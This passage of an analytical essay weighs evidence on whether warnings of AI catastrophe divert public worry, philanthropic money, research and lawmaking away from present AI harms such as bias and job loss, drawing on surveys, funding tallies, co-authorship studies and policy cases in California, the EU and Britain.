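The idea that one fear leaves less room for another is older than the dispute about AI. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term "finite pool of worry" to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer (1991). The psychologist Elke Weber later applied it to climate change. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she argued that worry drives people to protect themselves, and that global warming doesn't worry them because its effects seem abstract and far off. She considered more vivid warnings, but cautioned that they might make people worry less about other dangers.

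Her main evidence came from farmers in Argentina. They worked through two versions of a planning exercise and rated how much they worried about politics, the weather, the cost of supplies and the price of crops. The second version added a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. Their worry about the climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. Farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 in one version and −0.47 in the other.

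This is limited evidence for a well-known theory. Ekinci and Van Lange (2023) point out in *Lost in between crises* that only 14 farmers took part. Neither of these correlations passes the usual 5% significance test, which with 14 people requires a correlation stronger than about 0.53 in either direction.

There is some evidence from public opinion that one worry can displace another. The share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, while the financial crisis was spreading. Ekinci and Van Lange say that voters may instead have been following a change in what politicians were telling them.

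A rival theory, affect generalisation, predicts that a person who becomes anxious about one danger will see others as more threatening too. The psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky published evidence for it in 1983. The small rises in Hoes and Gilardi's table fit this theory better than the finite-pool theory, although only the February rise in AI's perceived capability for immediate harm passes the adjusted test.

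### Worry and attention during the pandemic

COVID-19 let psychologists compare the two theories, because it suddenly gave almost everyone something new to worry about. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. The average answer did not change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about the respondent's own family, it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the greater threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

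Yet people were talking about the climate much less. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of British tweets in the year before the pandemic and in 0.064% between March and August 2020. Google searches about the climate rose sharply after Greta Thunberg's speech to the United Nations in September 2019 but had fallen to new lows by the following summer, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020).

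Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same difference between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about COVID-19 and paid more attention to it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers concluded that attention may be finite, but found little evidence that worry is.

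Worry can outlast attention because it can be a standing judgement that a person recalls when needed, even if they are now reading about or discussing something else. A father whose child is in hospital may not think about his mortgage for a week, but if a friend asks, he will say that it still worries him. A survey about climate change likewise brings the subject back to mind, so it may record steady worry in people who have stopped reading about it or writing to their representatives.

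Hoes and Gilardi asked every participant about immediate harms, so their experiments have the same limitation. They found that catastrophe headlines did not reliably lower the concern people expressed when asked. The experiments don't show what people would have thought about unprompted, which may matter more in politics.

Weber describes another way that people could do less about a danger while worrying about it just as much. People who take one step against a danger often don't take a second, as if the first were enough. In one study, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or sign up for crop insurance. Similarly, a voter who has signed a petition about superintelligence might feel that she has done her part on AI and ignore a campaign about biased software. This is more likely if people think of AI as a single danger. Hoes and Gilardi's data suggest that they don't,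 since ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters.

Ekinci and Van Lange tested whether reading about one threat changes how people act on other problems. In their first experiment, 402 British adults read about either the threat of COVID-19 or the history of doors. The pandemic text made people more anxious, but it did not change their environmental behaviour or intentions. A second experiment, on helping refugees, had a similar result. Like the Zurich experiments, these used one short text, and the participants had already lived with the pandemic for a year.

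Some evidence supports the idea of a finite pool of worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) covers nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022. When COVID-19 surged, posts about climate change contained less fear and anxiety, even after the researchers allowed for news coverage, natural disasters and major political events. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. Because people post unprompted, their posts may reveal a loss of concern that surveys miss. But the most anxious people may have been posting about the virus instead, which would have lowered the average fear in climate posts without anyone worrying less about the climate. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's climate anxiety, calls the evidence for the finite pool mixed and cites findings that worry about the climate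 falls during wars.

The results for climate change may not carry over to AI, partly because AI's present harms are less familiar. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry by 2020. Fewer people had spent years worrying about biased algorithms, so warnings of catastrophe may reduce that concern more easily.

The answer also depends on whether people see the dangers as related. In a 2020 poster with early results, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, Sisco and colleagues found that when attention to COVID-19 rose on Twitter and in the news, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but attention to the economy and unemployment rose. Extinction and biased software are both AI issues, and the same journalist may write about both, so attention to one could raise attention to the other. But the pandemic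 was putting people out of work, whereas a warning about superintelligence does not make biased software more harmful.

### Searches and followers in 2023

Erich Grunewald looked for signs in the AI debate itself that warnings of catastrophe had drawn attention away from present harms. He works on AI governance and places himself closer to those who worry about extinction. His data cover the spring of 2023, when the letter calling for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and the one-sentence statement on extinction all came within about ten weeks.

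If the warnings had drawn attention away from present harms, fewer people should have looked up those harms or the critics who write about them. Grunewald found that Google searches for most of these topics held steady or rose. The critics' Twitter followings also grew at least as fast as before, and Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers around that time. Follower counts are a weak measure, though, because people rarely unfollow someone they have stopped reading.

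More searches could simply reflect excitement about ChatGPT, so Grunewald also built a statistical model to try to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. The model estimates how searches for each of his 14 topics change when searches about existential risk rise by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies. For ten topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Of the other four, searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, by 0.3. Searches for AI ethics fell by 0.1 and those for copyright by 0.3. A change of 0.3 is modest and would move a typical week from the middle of the range to about the 62nd percentile.

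Searches about copyright were 1.3 standard deviations higher after the warnings than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. If the model is right, they would have risen further without the talk of extinction.

The two clear gains were for a critic and a campaigning organisation, while the two clear losses were for topics. Perhaps journalists who covered the warnings quoted critics, and readers looked up the critics but not what they were worried about. Four results are too few to establish that.

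Grunewald admits that the model leaves out other influences. For example, a lawsuit by novelists might prompt searches for copyright in a week when extinction was out of the news, and this could show up in the model as an effect of the warnings. His evidence makes a collapse of attention to present harms in 2023 unlikely, but it can't rule out smaller losses of the kind he estimated for copyright.

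### Majorities that hold both concerns

Americans had had much more time to become distracted by October 2026, when the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, published a poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. If 80% chose each, at least 60% must have chosen both, because at most 40% could have left out one or the other.

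Only about half of these people gave the same rating to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, so they were not simply calling everything important. However, the questions only roughly separated concern about extinction from concern about present harm. A person may want AI under human control because of a faulty self-driving car, and may want workers protected from job losses that have not happened yet.

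The poll shows that people can hold both concerns at once, which rules out the crudest version of the finite-pool idea, that one worry leaves no room for another. It can't show how one concern affects the other, because nobody knows how many Americans would have given high priority to protecting workers if they had never heard warnings of extinction from AI.

A series of polls showing both concerns rising together would not settle the question either, because something else could have raised both. News that a company had replaced its staff with AI agents might make people fear for their jobs and also wonder who controls the agents. Some people are also generally more anxious than others, so those who fear extinction would tend to fear unemployment too, even if neither fear affected the other.

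Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same people before and after a burst of warnings, and comparing those who saw the warnings with similar people who did not. They could ask an open question about what worries people, so that respondents would have to bring up fraud or lost jobs themselves. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press, put the loss of jobs first, including his own, and also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". One interview can't show whether he would worry more about his job if he had never heard of the film.

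## Are money, research and law-making diverted?

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured worry, so they don't settle whether concern about long-range risk has diverted money, researchers or lawmakers' time from present harms. A person can worry about both at once, but the money a foundation spends on one, or the time a legislature spends on it, can't also go to the other.

Most of the evidence about institutions is counts of grants, papers and laws, which don't show what would have happened without the warnings. To show that the warnings crowded out work on present harms, a study would have to compare donors, researchers or governments that took them more seriously with otherwise similar ones that took them less seriously.

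### Grants after the warnings of 2023

Besides data on searches and followers, Erich Grunewald collected data on grants made by the Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation, two large American donors that support organisations working on present harms. If warnings of extinction had drawn money away, those organisations should have found it harder to raise funds after the spring of 2023.

Funding for work on present harms seems to have grown. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from $114,000 a year to about $443,000. Ford's support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two, or about 65% more per year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms,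 though they set no timetable.

Grunewald concluded only that the worst and most immediate losses had not occurred. Foundations can take months to arrange a grant, so a change of priorities might not have shown up yet. MacArthur may also have made its 2023 grants before the warnings. His figures cover just three organisations, all of which had won grants from these donors before. A new group turned down for its first grant would not appear in them.

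### What donors spent in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the sums were much larger. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, lists 11 philanthropic funders with their giving for 2025 and expected giving for 2026. No equivalent list exists for present harms, but two big commitments give a rough idea of the scale. Ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years to the Humanity AI initiative, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the initiative's 2026 grants. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which promotes AI for public purposes, gave more than $75 million in 2025, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025).

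| Spending | Amount | Who counted it |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 11 funders, 2025 | about $550 million | Sum of the bulletin's figures |
| AI safety, the same funders, 2026 | about $1.8 billion | Sum of the bulletin's forecasts |
| Humanity AI, yearly average of the pledge | $100 million | The foundations themselves |
| Humanity AI, grants announced in 2026 | more than $18 million | The foundations themselves |
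| McGovern Foundation, 2025 | more than $75 million | The foundation itself |

The totals for AI safety are rough. The bulletin used the public grants of two funds for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), by far the largest funder. Those grants came to $400 million in 2025, and the bulletin projects $1 billion for 2026. It doubled the amount for the first half of 2026 to estimate the full year for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. The sum could be too high, because some funders give through others on the list, or too low, because Coefficient Giving also makes grants it doesn't publish.

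"AI safety" is also broader than long-range risk. The OpenAI Foundation's safety programme, on which the bulletin expects it to spend $250 million in 2026, covers AI's effects on young people. The bulletin also counts as AI safety funding all 89 of the 2025 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which looked at the websites of the same 89 organisations, put only 86% of the money under AI.

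The figures for present harms are even less precise. Humanity AI covers democracy, education, culture, work and security, and some of its grants will promote good uses of AI rather than address harms. Its 2026 grants included $500,000 for the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on labour, the climate and government. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's grants helped to pay for farming advice and forecasts of medical need after disasters. The foundation lists 149 grants, including $500,000 to the American Civil Liberties Union's foundation for policy analysis and tests for online discrimination.

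Even allowing for large errors, these philanthropists give several times as much to AI safety as to present harms, and the gap is widening. The ratio for society as a whole could be quite different, because the table leaves out companies and governments. A regulator that investigates a biased hiring tool spends public money on a present harm, and Canada and Germany have promised public money to LawZero.

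Giving to AI safety is expected to rise by about $1.25 billion between 2025 and 2026, so even a low rate of diversion would matter. If donors would otherwise have spent a tenth of that increase on present harms, work on those harms would lose $125 million, more than Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year. Nobody has measured the rate, and it could be zero.

### What the donors would have funded instead

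The largest donors to work on present harms and to work on long-range risk are mostly different people. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* described the same division in 2023, when the Ford Foundation was paying for work on algorithms that disadvantage disabled people and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation was the main supporter of the Center for AI Safety. When Moskovitz gives more to safety, Ford's funding for present harms does not shrink unless its own trustees decide to follow him.

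A better guide to who lost out is what Moskovitz and Tuna would otherwise have funded. They are among a group of donors influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) suggests that AI and other long-range causes have drawn these donors' money away from global health. The 2025 figures are a rough estimate, and a later update changed some of the conclusions. If the pattern is real, the people who lost out were patients in poor countries, not people harmed by biased software. Richards and colleagues warned in 2023 that making extinction by AI a priority could similarly distract from climate change, pandemics and other problems outside AI.

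Funding to address present harms can grow independently of worry about extinction. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes Humanity AI as an attempt to reduce wealthy developers' control over AI during an investment frenzy. An AI boom can therefore attract donors worried about jobs and art as well as donors worried about extinction. Without warnings about extinction, Humanity AI might have raised the same amount, or more.

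A convincing test would take donors who funded work on present harms before 2023 and compare those who later took up extinction risk with those who didn't. If the first group then cut its grants for present harms, or raised them more slowly than the second, that would be evidence of crowding out. The OpenAI Foundation will also be worth watching, because it funds both AI safety and work on AI's economic effects from one budget. It expects to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, so giving more to one cause would mean giving less to another or raising the total.

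### Two research fields that seldom write together

Researchers who study long-range risk usually call their field AI safety, while those who study present harms call theirs AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups work together. They collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. A keyword search and a check by a language model reduced these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

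Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. If specialists in the two fields had chosen their co-authors at random, the share would have been about half.

The 83.1% probably exaggerates the separation. About 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields, and the figure seems to leave them out or assign each of them to one side. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with their own kind. For every 100 links between the fields, those percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. The share of links that stay inside a field is then:

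(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

This matches the published figure exactly, with no room for a third group of authors who do both.

Roytburg and Miller also found that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But shuffling the field labels at random only lowered the figure to 52.9%, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with the split between safety and ethics. A clearer sign of division is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

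Two fields can be separate whether or not they compete. Chemists and historians rarely write papers together, though they seldom want the same grant, while two cancer laboratories may never write together because they do. Roytburg and Miller suggest, without testing either explanation, that the distraction argument helped to divide the fields, as did a belief among engineers that ethicists' advice is too vague to build into software.

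The numbers of safety and ethics papers are nearly equal, which gives little support to critics who say safety draws researchers away from ethics, since a field losing researchers should eventually publish less. But a six-year total can hide a decline in the later years, and two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics, which raises the count of ethics papers.

### Shared problems, separate papers

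*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared what the fields of AI ethics and AI safety study. It used 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The two totals are similar because of how the papers were collected, so they don't show the relative size of the fields.

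AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, and how to make up for weak regulation. Both also try to teach systems human values. But the two fields also differ greatly. For example, only the ethics papers dealt with people who cannot appeal against an automated decision, and only the safety papers dealt with AI agents that improve themselves.

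Money for one field could help the other where their problems overlap. Roytburg and Miller point out that the tools safety researchers use to look inside a model could also help auditors look for bias. A grant for research on detecting deception might then help explain why a bank's software rejects certain applicants.

Few papers so far connect AI safety with AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify how each paper treated the other field, and it labelled 95.4% of them "disengagement". Most of these didn't discuss the other field. Only 59 papers brought the two fields' problems together in depth, and none of those was about making models robust against attack, a major subject in safety. Another 32 tried to discredit the other side, and ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do so. Outright hostility is therefore much rarer in research papers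 than the public quarrel suggests.

These numbers are approximate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, but changed some of their scores after reading the model's reasons, so their final agreement with it was not fully independent. They did not study funding and list its influence as an open question.

Finding out whether safety has drawn researchers away from ethics would require tracking careers and the grants that fund them. One could compare universities that received large safety grants after 2023 with similar universities that didn't. If the grants diverted researchers, more ethics researchers would switch to safety at the funded universities, or fewer new students would choose ethics. The comparison should include new students because records wouldn't show someone who chose safety at the start of a doctorate as having left ethics.

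### Harms left out of sight

The claim that long-range worry distracts governments is about which problems reach their agenda at all. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that a "visibility gap" has opened between the harms researchers document and the risks governments discuss. Most of them worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms to individuals, societies and the natural world into 14 categories, including discrimination, theft of creative work, exploitation of workers and the use of natural resources.

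They contrast this range with the subjects of two international efforts, Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, in which seven rich democracies drew up guidance for AI developers. They think technical ideas of safety and speculative catastrophes dominated both. The people AI harms most also have little say in how governments regulate it. A company that discovers racial bias in its hiring software may see the bias mainly as a risk to its reputation, and if companies and technical experts set the agenda, officials may come to see it that way too.

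The summit's programme gives this argument some support. According to Grunewald, three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to play down bias or lost jobs, but thought existing international bodies and national institutions could handle them better. Swoboda and colleagues find that reasonable and note that climate summits likewise focus on global warming rather than local air pollution. The organisers' defence holds only if those institutions deal with the harms left to them.

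The Hiroshima process fits the argument less well, because its code of conduct for developers lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks they should address. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed academic papers, not government documents, so their review is much better evidence of the range of documented harms than of what governments ignored. A fuller test would classify the agendas of comparable meetings before and after spring 2023 and check whether bias and labour lost time only at meetings that added extinction as a topic.

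Grunewald thought the strongest evidence from 2023 was President Biden's executive order on AI, which even Joy Buolamwini called "quite comprehensive". American lawmakers also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy, elections and workers' rights, although introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including its provisions on both present and long-range risks.

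### California

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the deepfake bills and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. These decisions count against the idea that long-range worry had come to dominate California's politics. Swoboda and colleagues report that Newsom also feared SB 1047 would burden the state's AI companies and slow innovation.

But a list of the bills the governor signed or vetoed leaves out those that died in the legislature. In the same session, legislators considered AB 2930, which would have required organisations to check automated decision tools for discrimination, but it never reached a final vote. That bill was closer than the deepfake bills to what critics such as Crawford and Calo were asking for.

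The following year, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. He also signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. Both laws took effect in January 2026. But he vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers.

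Business opposition explains the failure of both SB 7, a bill protecting workers, and SB 1047, an earlier bill on catastrophic risk. Newsom's stated objection to SB 7 was that it would burden even businesses that used harmless tools, and he had made a similar complaint about SB 1047. A critic could point out that SB 7 failed in the same year that a law on catastrophic risk passed, but competition between the two kinds of risk would explain at most the failure of SB 7.

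SB 53 probably does little for present harms directly. It requires a developer to report a loss of control that injures someone, but not to report that its model treats job applicants unfairly. The bill also may not have taken time away from work on bias. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, is best known for his housing bills, so he might otherwise have worked on housing.

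Showing that SB 1047 crowded out other bills would require records of committee time and staff from California and from states with similar politics that had no bill on catastrophic risk. The critics would have a strong case if California's bills on bias and workplace software began to receive fewer hearings or fail more often once SB 1047 appeared, while those in the other states did not. Comparing a few famous bills isn't enough, because they also differed in cost, sponsors and opponents.

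### The European Union

On its face, the EU's experience in 2026 fits the distraction claim better than California's does. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots. The high-risk rules cover software that helps choose employees, assess loans or guide the police, so they deal mostly with present harms. They were due to apply from August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026 as planned.

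Those rules include a duty to assess the most capable models for large-scale dangers, among them loss of control. Europe might seem, from the dates alone, to have put long-range risk first.

Costs to industry and unfinished technical standards explain the delay better. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and it presented the change as part of a programme to reduce the cost of regulation. In a letter that July, the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year delay covering both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The duties on general-purpose models were harder to postpone because they began a month after the letter.

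The two sets of rules are also not neatly divided. Every developer of a general-purpose model must respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data, both of which matter to artists and publishers today. The amendments that delayed the high-risk duties also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, which suggests that lawmakers had not lost sight of present harms.

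The EU has also delayed rules unrelated to AI. In April 2025 it postponed duties on many companies to report on their environmental and social effects, again to reduce costs. Fear of superintelligence can't plausibly explain that delay. If the EU was postponing costly rules across many subjects, the duties on high-risk AI would probably have been late even without that fear.

The critics could still be right about the narrower claim that work on general-purpose models took staff time away from other AI rules. The Commission has a limited number of officials who understand AI, and those who wrote guidance for general-purpose models could not also write guidance for hiring software. To show that this caused the delay, one would need to know how the Commission divided its staff and whether work on the high-risk standards slowed when people moved to general-purpose models. A direct transfer of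 staff is less likely because European standards bodies, not the Commission, were writing those standards.

### Britain

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. The original plan included testing for dangerous abilities, loss of control and effects on society, such as biased output. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious security risks, such as AI that helps people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

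This is the clearest of the three cases in which a government body stopped working on a present harm. But the institute also took on other present harms, setting up a team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and images of child abuse. These crimes already have many victims. The new remit favours harms that the police and security services would recognise, whether present or future, over unfair treatment by ordinary institutions.

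Long-range worry may have made this easier. An institute created to deal with the gravest dangers can describe bias as a side issue, and Domínguez Hernández and colleagues had warned against such a narrow idea of safety a year earlier. Another possible explanation is political. The announcement came three days after the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Britain was trying to stay close to the Trump administration. In June 2025 the United States also removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. Zvi Mowshowitz has suggested that American officials had come to associate the word with bias, which would fit both decisions. If he is right, bias was a political liability for the people who worked on extinction risk, and they had a reason to drop the issue.

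Records of the institute's staff and spending by subject, before and after February 2025, would help distinguish these explanations. If the people who had worked on bias moved to loss of control, long-range risk would have crowded out the work on bias, but if they moved to fraud and child abuse, work on other present harms would have displaced it. If a different British regulator took up the work on bias with new money, the institute would have narrowed its remit without any loss to the people whom biased systems harm.

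## Does public concern change AI policy?

People who want to use fear of AI to fund safer design, win a pause or get stricter rules on biased software all assume that governments respond to public fear. People who want to reassure the public assume so too, since they worry about the laws frightened voters will demand. Researchers have tested this assumption on many other subjects and disagree about how far it holds.

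In a 2003 review, the sociologist Paul Burstein found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases researchers had tested, and more strongly on issues people cared about. But in 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American policy with public opinion on 1,779 questions and found that the average citizen's preferences made almost no difference once they accounted for the wishes of affluent people and organised interest groups. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described another obstacle, which he called the issue-attention cycle. An alarming event alerts the public to a problem, but interest fades as people gradually learn what it would cost to solve. Programmes that governments start during the alarm often continue after interest has faded.

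### How a majority can lose

A politician seeking re-election weighs how many votes a position will win or lose, which depends on the issue's salience (how much it affects people's votes) as well as the size of the majority. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 70% want stricter rules on AI and 30% do not. If 1% of the supporters would switch their vote over the issue, backing the rules wins 700 votes. If 5% of the opponents would switch, opposing the rules wins 1,500, so the candidate gains a net 800 votes by siding with the minority.

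Public attention also affects who shapes policy. When few voters follow a complicated subject, officials and the companies they regulate tend to settle it among themselves, which political scientists call "board room politics". A legislator who hears only from lobbyists may not know that most constituents disagree with the lobbyists.

AI policy can differ a lot from what most people say they want. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented regulations that aimed at either safety or innovation, put either a government or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. Americans shared this preference and also favoured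 government authority over self-regulation by companies. But Lundgren and Tallberg compared the approaches of the European Union, China and the United States, and judged American policy the furthest from what people wanted, including Americans.

Choosing between invented regulations costs a respondent nothing, so the survey can't show how many people would vote on the issue.

### What makes legislators take notice

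Legislators have to pay attention to AI before they can pass a law on it. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined whether Congress's attention to AI follows the public's. He collected about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag for AI from 2017 to 2019, and the 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress sent in the same years. He used keywords to identify tweets about innovation and the economy, ethics and social harm, and competition with other countries.

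He then compared the two sets of messages week by week. The table shows how many extra messages Congress sent when the number of public messages on the same subject was one standard deviation higher.

| Subject | Extra messages from Congress in a week | Rise over the usual number | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation and the economy | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
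| Ethics and social harm | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition with other countries | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

An equivalent rise in messages from Congress was associated with only 2.4% more messages from the public, which suggests the public was leading. A second analysis, which included the New York Times and allowed for delays of up to two weeks, gave similar results.

Schiff concluded that the public influences congressional attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but has no special influence on attention to ethical questions. The evidence for a difference between economics and ethics is weak. The P-value for ethics implies a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, so the data are consistent with anything from a 5% fall to a 31% rise, a range that includes the 20% rise for economic messages.

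Over those three years, the share of Congress's AI messages that mentioned ethics grew from almost nothing to about half, while the share among the public rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Legislators may have picked up the subject from academics, campaigners and journalists rather than from the public.

People who add an AI hashtag to their messages are unlikely to be typical voters, and many probably work in the industry. A news story could have prompted both the public and Congress to post in the same week, so Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of cause and effect. The largest effect in the table is about one and a half extra messages a week from all of Congress. Because the data end in 2019 and the ethics category covers everything from racial bias to safety, they can't show whether fear of extinction would have had more or less effect.

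Schiff and Schiff (2023) provide firmer evidence about causes in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, an experiment in which they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some offered expert information, and the control emails described only the think tank. Compared with the control, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, which the researchers treated as equally effective. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition, which is another reason to doubt that legislators care only about the economy.

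Engagement here meant clicking on a link, or signing up for a webinar and attending it. An office might click out of curiosity and never support a bill. The percentages are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices would have responded to the control version, a story would have led 34 more to respond. The emails came from an organisation with expertise, so the experiment is better evidence of how campaigners can get legislators' attention than of how legislators react to a worried public.

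### Comments that governments asked for

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined three public consultations on AI. The United States received 326 comments in early 2024 on whether developers should be free to publish the inner workings of powerful models. Colombia received 73 on a national AI plan, and Australia received 510 on how to support responsible use of AI.

Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the three governments was truly responsive. Colombia gave people just over a week to comment and published its final plan six days later, with the same structure as the draft. Its science ministry told the researchers that staff had analysed the comments and used them to refine the plan, but the plan did not identify any changes made in response. The American agency said it had listened to people's concerns but did not explain how they had influenced its report.

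Australia did the most. It held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and a series of smaller meetings. Its published response matched people's concerns to particular measures, including a temporary group of experts to advise on safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still didn't think the comments had changed policy, though a more generous reader could call these measures a modest response.

The comments may have had an influence that was not documented. Many commenters opposed restricting open models, and the American report recommended against doing so for the time being. The comments might have persuaded officials, or officials might have reached the same view independently.

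Because so few people took part, officials also had a reason to discount what they heard. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, which few people without a professional interest would try to answer. In Colombia, more than half of the comments came from academics. Australia may have attracted more comments partly because people already knew about the harm done by Robodebt, a government scheme that had unlawfully used an algorithm to demand repayment of welfare benefits. Australia's consultation overlapped with the official report on the scheme.

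### Support for regulation, and what parties do with it

Local officials in the United States became more willing to regulate AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT. For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 officials about six months before the release and another 504 about six months after it. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%.

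The officials' expectations of harm did not change significantly over the same year. They were already worried about surveillance and misinformation in 2022, so ChatGPT may have made regulation seem more urgent to them without making AI seem more dangerous. But the researchers surveyed different people each time and had no comparison group, so they can't rule out other causes.

Across both surveys, 57% of the officials thought their local governments were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. By November 2026, Ohio alone had 125 local moratoriums, or temporary bans, on building data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*).

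More public attention can also make a law harder to pass, because it gives the parties a reason to take opposite sides. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied state AI laws from 2019 to 2022, when both parties often supported them. They surveyed 129 state legislators and traced four debates over new laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Sponsors had avoided party conflict by relying on independent experts, choosing flexible rules, and presenting AI as part of a policy area where the parties were not already fighting. For example, a sponsor might present a rule about algorithms as a matter of insurance pricing rather than policing.

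These opportunities narrowed as lobbyists became better organised, legislators proposed tougher rules, and AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties. The case studies cover only laws that passed, so they can't show how many bills failed because of party conflict. But they suggest that public concern can help put AI on the agenda and then make agreement harder.

### What voters did in November 2026

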